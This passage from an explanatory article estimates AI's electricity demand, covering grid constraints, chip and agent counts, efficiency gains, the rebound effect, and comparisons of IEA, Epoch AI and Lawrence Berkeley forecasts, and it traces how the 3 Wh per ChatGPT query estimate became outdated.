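Electricity can hold AI back even if its cost is low. According to the same post, a company that can afford power may still be unable to get it, because permits and grid connections take years. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies short of grid connections have turned to gas turbines on their own sites. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online this way in 122 days.

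The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, is less sure that on-site gas is a shortcut. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* states that turbines are scarce and that a site relying on them needs 30% to 70% extra generating capacity for reliability. Using satellite tracking, the agency found that only about a fifth of these projects in the United States had started clearing land or building.

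### Counting chips

If 100 million people used agents as heavily as Hausfather, their computing would draw 12.5 GW. In Wickham's server, each GB300 chip and its share of the machine draws about 1.6 kilowatts, or 1.7 with Google's data-centre overhead. At that rate, 12.5 GW would run about 7 million of these chips day and night, or 12 million of the older H100s. The GB300 count is probably too high, because Hausfather's energy factors aren't based on chips that new.

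At $35 billion per gigawatt, the data centres would cost about $440 billion, and their electricity about $11 billion a year. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on all their capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. One year of their spending could therefore pay for this case, but the 750 GW case would cost $26 trillion.

The AI industry may run short of memory before it runs short of money. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The IEA expects the current shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) lists this memory among the bottlenecks for new data centres, along with transformers, gas turbines, grid connections, new transmission lines and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors.

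Estimates of how many AI workers the world could run usually start from chips and leave out energy. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) of Epoch AI divided the tokens OpenAI's chips could produce in a day by the tokens a person "processes" in a day of reading, thinking and writing. They put OpenAI's computing power for running models at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, or about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. They concluded that OpenAI could deploy tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks.

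The 480,000 H100s in their estimate would draw about 0.5 GW at 1,050 watts each. If "tens of millions" of digital workers means 50 million, each uses about 240 Wh a day, compared with 160 Wh for a brain over a working day. The two figures are close even though the method doesn't use any data on brains, but it assumes that one of the model's tokens is worth as much as one of the person's.

Caseymilkweed estimated a much higher figure, about half an hour of an H100 for each hour of expert work that models can already do. That is 4.2 kWh per working day, more than Hausfather's agents used. At that rate, doing the work of 100 million people would take about 17 million H100s and 17.5 GW, and the roughly 4 million H100 equivalents that existed at the end of 2024 could have matched only 8 million experts at a time.

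*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital employees, but how many people each one equals depends on the task. Because digital employees write code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as people, the blog post counts their output as equal to that of 68 to 680 million humans. They have no such advantage on work that involves clicking through ordinary software, where the best agent succeeded about as often as people did on a standard test and agents typically need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

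The most recent estimate, by Jason Li and summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. An OpenAI researcher's 46 agent-hours a day amount to 1.9 agents running around the clock, so 100 million people using agents at that rate would need 190 million, more than the top of Li's range for frontier agents.

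Li's estimate provides another check on the 750 GW. AI computing used tens of gigawatts in mid-2026 and has roughly doubled each year, so the chips shipped through 2027 might draw about 80 GW. If 33 to 171 million agents shared that power, each would use 0.5 to 2.4 kilowatts. At that rate, 190 million agents would need 90 to 460 GW. The dollar conversion probably overstates the power, but the total is still not small.

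### Efficiency gains and what they are up against

All these figures describe 2026, and the energy needed for a given piece of work is falling fast. Hausfather writes in The Climate Brink that the calculations an AI chip can do per joule have doubled about every two years, and also that they have grown 150-fold since 2016. Doubling every two years would give only a 32-fold increase in a decade. Part of the difference probably comes from chips using shorter, less precise numbers, and that shortening can't go on much longer.

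Better software and smaller models have saved more energy than better chips. Google reported that the energy for its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. That implies the median prompt used nearly 8 Wh in May 2024, far above other estimates for a chatbot answer at the time. Some of the drop may have come from better batching as the service grew, or from a smaller model becoming the one that sets Google's median.

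Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft estimate that improvements in models, serving software and hardware could together cut energy use another 8 to 20-fold. Some of these improvements are already under way. OpenAI says in *The work now within reach* that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving users by 20%. The company's first chip, Jalapeño, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems it was tested against. Those tests used the chips' peak speed and rated power, so the saving in a real data centre could differ.

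Prices have fallen about as fast as energy use. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

Here is what each of these gains would do to the 750 GW case if people used no more AI than the median OpenAI researcher did in October:

| Improvement | Size | What 750 GW becomes |
|---|---|---|
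| Ten years of better chips alone | 32-fold | 23 GW |
| Microsoft's combined gains, lower end | 8-fold | 94 GW |
| Microsoft's combined gains, upper end | 20-fold | 38 GW |
| One more year like Google's for the median prompt | 33-fold | 23 GW |

But use is also growing. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, a 20-fold rise, and revenue at the fastest-growing AI company has risen roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. People are also using AI for more demanding tasks. The IEA says that video generation, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. If one request in a thousand moves from chat to an agent that uses a thousand times the energy, total energy use roughly doubles.

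The factor of 75 Wh per dollar will not stay fixed either. If competition pushed prices down to the cost of computing, which was about 16 cents of each dollar Anthropic's customers paid, a dollar would buy about six times as much energy. Multiplying a forecast of AI revenue in 2030 by today's factor may therefore greatly underestimate the power needed.

### The rebound effect

When something becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper, and people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected energy saving that the extra use cancels. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total energy use rises, which is called the Jevons paradox after the economist who described it for coal and steam engines.

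According to the IEA, energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. As a rough calculation, if people had done the same tasks as the year before, a tenfold fall would have cut energy use to 0.1 of its earlier level, a saving of 0.9. Energy use rose to 1.5 instead, so extra use added 1.4, or about 156% of the saving. This implies that AI did about 15 times as much work.

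That 156% is an upper limit, because some of the growth came from better models and from more people hearing about them. Hausfather argues that if efficiency were going to reduce AI's energy use, a 150-fold gain would have done it by now. This is good evidence that efficiency alone doesn't reduce total energy use, but weak evidence that efficiency caused the rise. A cleaner test would be to cut the price of one model, change nothing else, and measure how much more people used it.

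As a counterexample from the same industry, Oviedo and colleagues point out that efficiency gains kept data centres' energy use in check while the internet and cloud computing grew. Demand rose then too, but not fast enough to cancel out the gains.

The size of the rebound should also depend on which efficiency improves. Electricity is under 1% of the price, so a better cooling system that saves 8% of a data centre's electricity lowers the price by less than a tenth of 1%, and hardly anyone will use more AI as a result. Halving the chip time per answer can nearly halve the price. The IEA's tenfold falls are mostly of this second kind, which is why use grew along with them.

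This reasoning fails where a company has more chips than power. A data centre at the limit of its grid connection can use any electricity it saves on cooling to run more chips, so its total electricity use stays the same and the rebound is 100%.

AI could also raise energy use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035 by boosting economic growth. One per cent of final energy consumption is about 1,200 TWh, more than the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. It also thinks well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save about 3% if companies adopted them widely.

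### What current forecasts assume

The IEA's 2025 report projected that the world's data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings* explains that this was the base case, one of four projections, and assumed that recent growth and efficiency gains would continue. The 2026 update raised the 2030 projection only slightly, to 950 TWh, and put use in 2025 at 485 TWh.

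Most of the increase comes from AI. Kauf's slides show electricity use by AI-focused data centres tripling over those five years, while use by other data centres grows 40%. These growth rates fit the totals only if AI-focused centres used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030, an average of 58 GW worldwide.

Ostrovsky's figure for Epoch AI, 100 GW for AI data centres in the United States alone, is much higher.

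| Forecast | What it covers | Energy in a year | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2026 update | All data centres in the world, 2030 | 950 TWh | 108 GW |
| AI share of the IEA forecast | AI-focused data centres in the world, 2030 | About 510 TWh | 58 GW |
| Ostrovsky, if trends continue | US AI data centres, end of the decade | 610 TWh if 70% busy | 70 GW if 70% busy |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2024 | All US data centres, 2028 | 325 to 580 TWh | 37 to 66 GW |

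The IEA and Epoch AI forecasts differ mainly in their growth rates. Epoch AI's researchers extend a trend in which the power needed to train a frontier model, and with it the demand from data centres, doubles every year. The IEA forecasts a tripling in five years, which is 25% a year, half the rate at which it found AI-focused data centres growing in 2025. It expects shortages of memory, grid connections and electrical equipment to slow growth before 2030, and sees more room for growth to exceed its forecast afterwards.

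Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley, a US government laboratory, based their forecast on estimates of how many AI chips manufacturers would ship, how much power each would draw and how busy it would be. They estimated that a fleet running at half its capacity on average would need connections for 74 to 132 GW, twice its average power. The range comes from different assumptions about shipments and operation. Some of the disagreement between headline numbers arises because some report average power and others report capacity.

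None of these forecasts starts from tasks. Kauf's slides even infer the tasks from the investment. They argue that simple text takes so little energy that today's data centres could write more than all the adults on Earth could read, so companies investing this much must expect a surge in agents. The claim about reading holds up, since at 0.8 Wh per 1,000 tokens, 485 TWh would produce enough text to keep six billion adults reading for about 14 hours a day for a year. But the investment could be a mistake, and then the forecast would be too high.

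A forecaster also has to decide how much of the power serves users. *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the agency as saying that AI's energy use "has already shifted decisively from training to inference". But OpenAI splits its capacity about evenly between research and users, and Anthropic spends less than a third of its computing budget on customers. The agency's statement and the company figures could both be true, because companies such as Google run models inside products with billions of users, and much of what labs call research is running models.

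If all their power went to users, 100 GW of data centres running at 70% of capacity could supply at most 560 million people who use agents as Hausfather does, or 9 million who use them like OpenAI's median researcher.

Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably manage to supply the power. Its generation has barely grown in decades mainly because demand hasn't, and companies that can afford the chips can afford the electricity. If data centres partly shut down when demand on the grid peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25% (the equivalent of 22 hours of full shutdown), the existing grid could supply another 76 GW. Ostrovsky notes, though, that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

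### How the 3 Wh figure went out of date

For about two years, the standard estimate of the energy used by a ChatGPT query was 3 Wh, ten times current estimates. It came from a 2023 article by Alex de Vries. Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026), much of which a chatbot wrote, explains the calculation. De Vries took another firm's estimate that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers using 564 megawatt-hours a day and divided that energy by an estimated 195 million requests a day, which gave at most 2.9 Wh per request.

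The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every server runs at maximum power all day. The 564 megawatt-hours a day works out to 6.5 kilowatts per server, the maximum rating of a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips. The estimate of the number of servers also assumed 2,000 tokens of output per request. Epoch AI, which later estimated 0.3 Wh per request, assumed 500 and names this as the most important reason for the difference. Assuming shorter answers accounts for a factor of four, and assuming servers run at 70% of maximum power accounts for another 1.4. Newer chips and a smaller model explain most of the rest.

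De Vries had offered 2.9 Wh as an upper limit, but other people dropped the "at most" when they repeated the figure. At 2.9 Wh each, a billion messages a day would need about 120 megawatts, compared with 12.5 megawatts at 0.3 Wh.

Forecasters could now make the opposite mistake and underestimate demand by assuming 0.3 Wh for every prompt. Hausfather's agents used about 150 Wh for each prompt he typed. If 2% of all prompts were like his and the rest were ordinary chat at 0.3 Wh, the average would be 3.3 Wh, slightly more than the old figure.
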